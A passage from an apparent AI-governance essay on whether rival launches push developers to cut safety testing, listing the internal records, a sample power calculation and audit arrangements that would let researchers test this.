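Anthropic's policy suggests that rivals matter, and OpenAI's cancelled launch shows that they don't always decide the outcome. But we can't determine from either case how much more likely a developer is to cut testing after a competitor moves, so the predictions about haste and falling behind remain unresolved.

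### Records that would allow a test

A proper test would include every planned release at several companies, whether or not the public heard about it. The most useful records would be:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Internal risk assessments, dated before launch | Whether the company released a model with tests unfinished or problems unsolved |
| Planned launch dates and every later change | How long delays lasted, and which launches moved forward |
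| Rivals' announcements, and when the company learned of them | Whether the rival's move came before the change of plan |
| Reasons that staff gave at the time | Whether they were worried about rivals, incidents, lawsuits or costs |
| Access limits and safeguards considered for each launch | Whether pressure affected who got the model, as well as when |

Researchers could then check whether companies moved launches earlier after a rival's surprise announcement. The announcement should be a surprise because companies might otherwise launch together for a shared reason, such as the arrival of new chips. If companies moved a launch earlier in 10% of ordinary fortnights and in 30% of those following a surprise, researchers would need about 62 fortnights of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If half of all fortnights followed a surprise,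 four companies could provide enough data in about 14 months. It would take longer in practice because one announcement can affect all four companies at once.

Researchers could use the same records to study the effect of falling behind, by comparing how much testing each company did when it was ahead and when it was behind. To study the effect of commitments, they would also need to know when each company found out that a rival had kept or broken one.

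Companies already produce some of this material. OpenAI's safety group receives reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a major launch. Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those from other developers' models, it must explain in the report how the comparison affected its assessment. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Auditors with permanent access could keep dated copies of such documents and the launch plans, so that a company couldn't revise its reasons after seeing how the release turned out.
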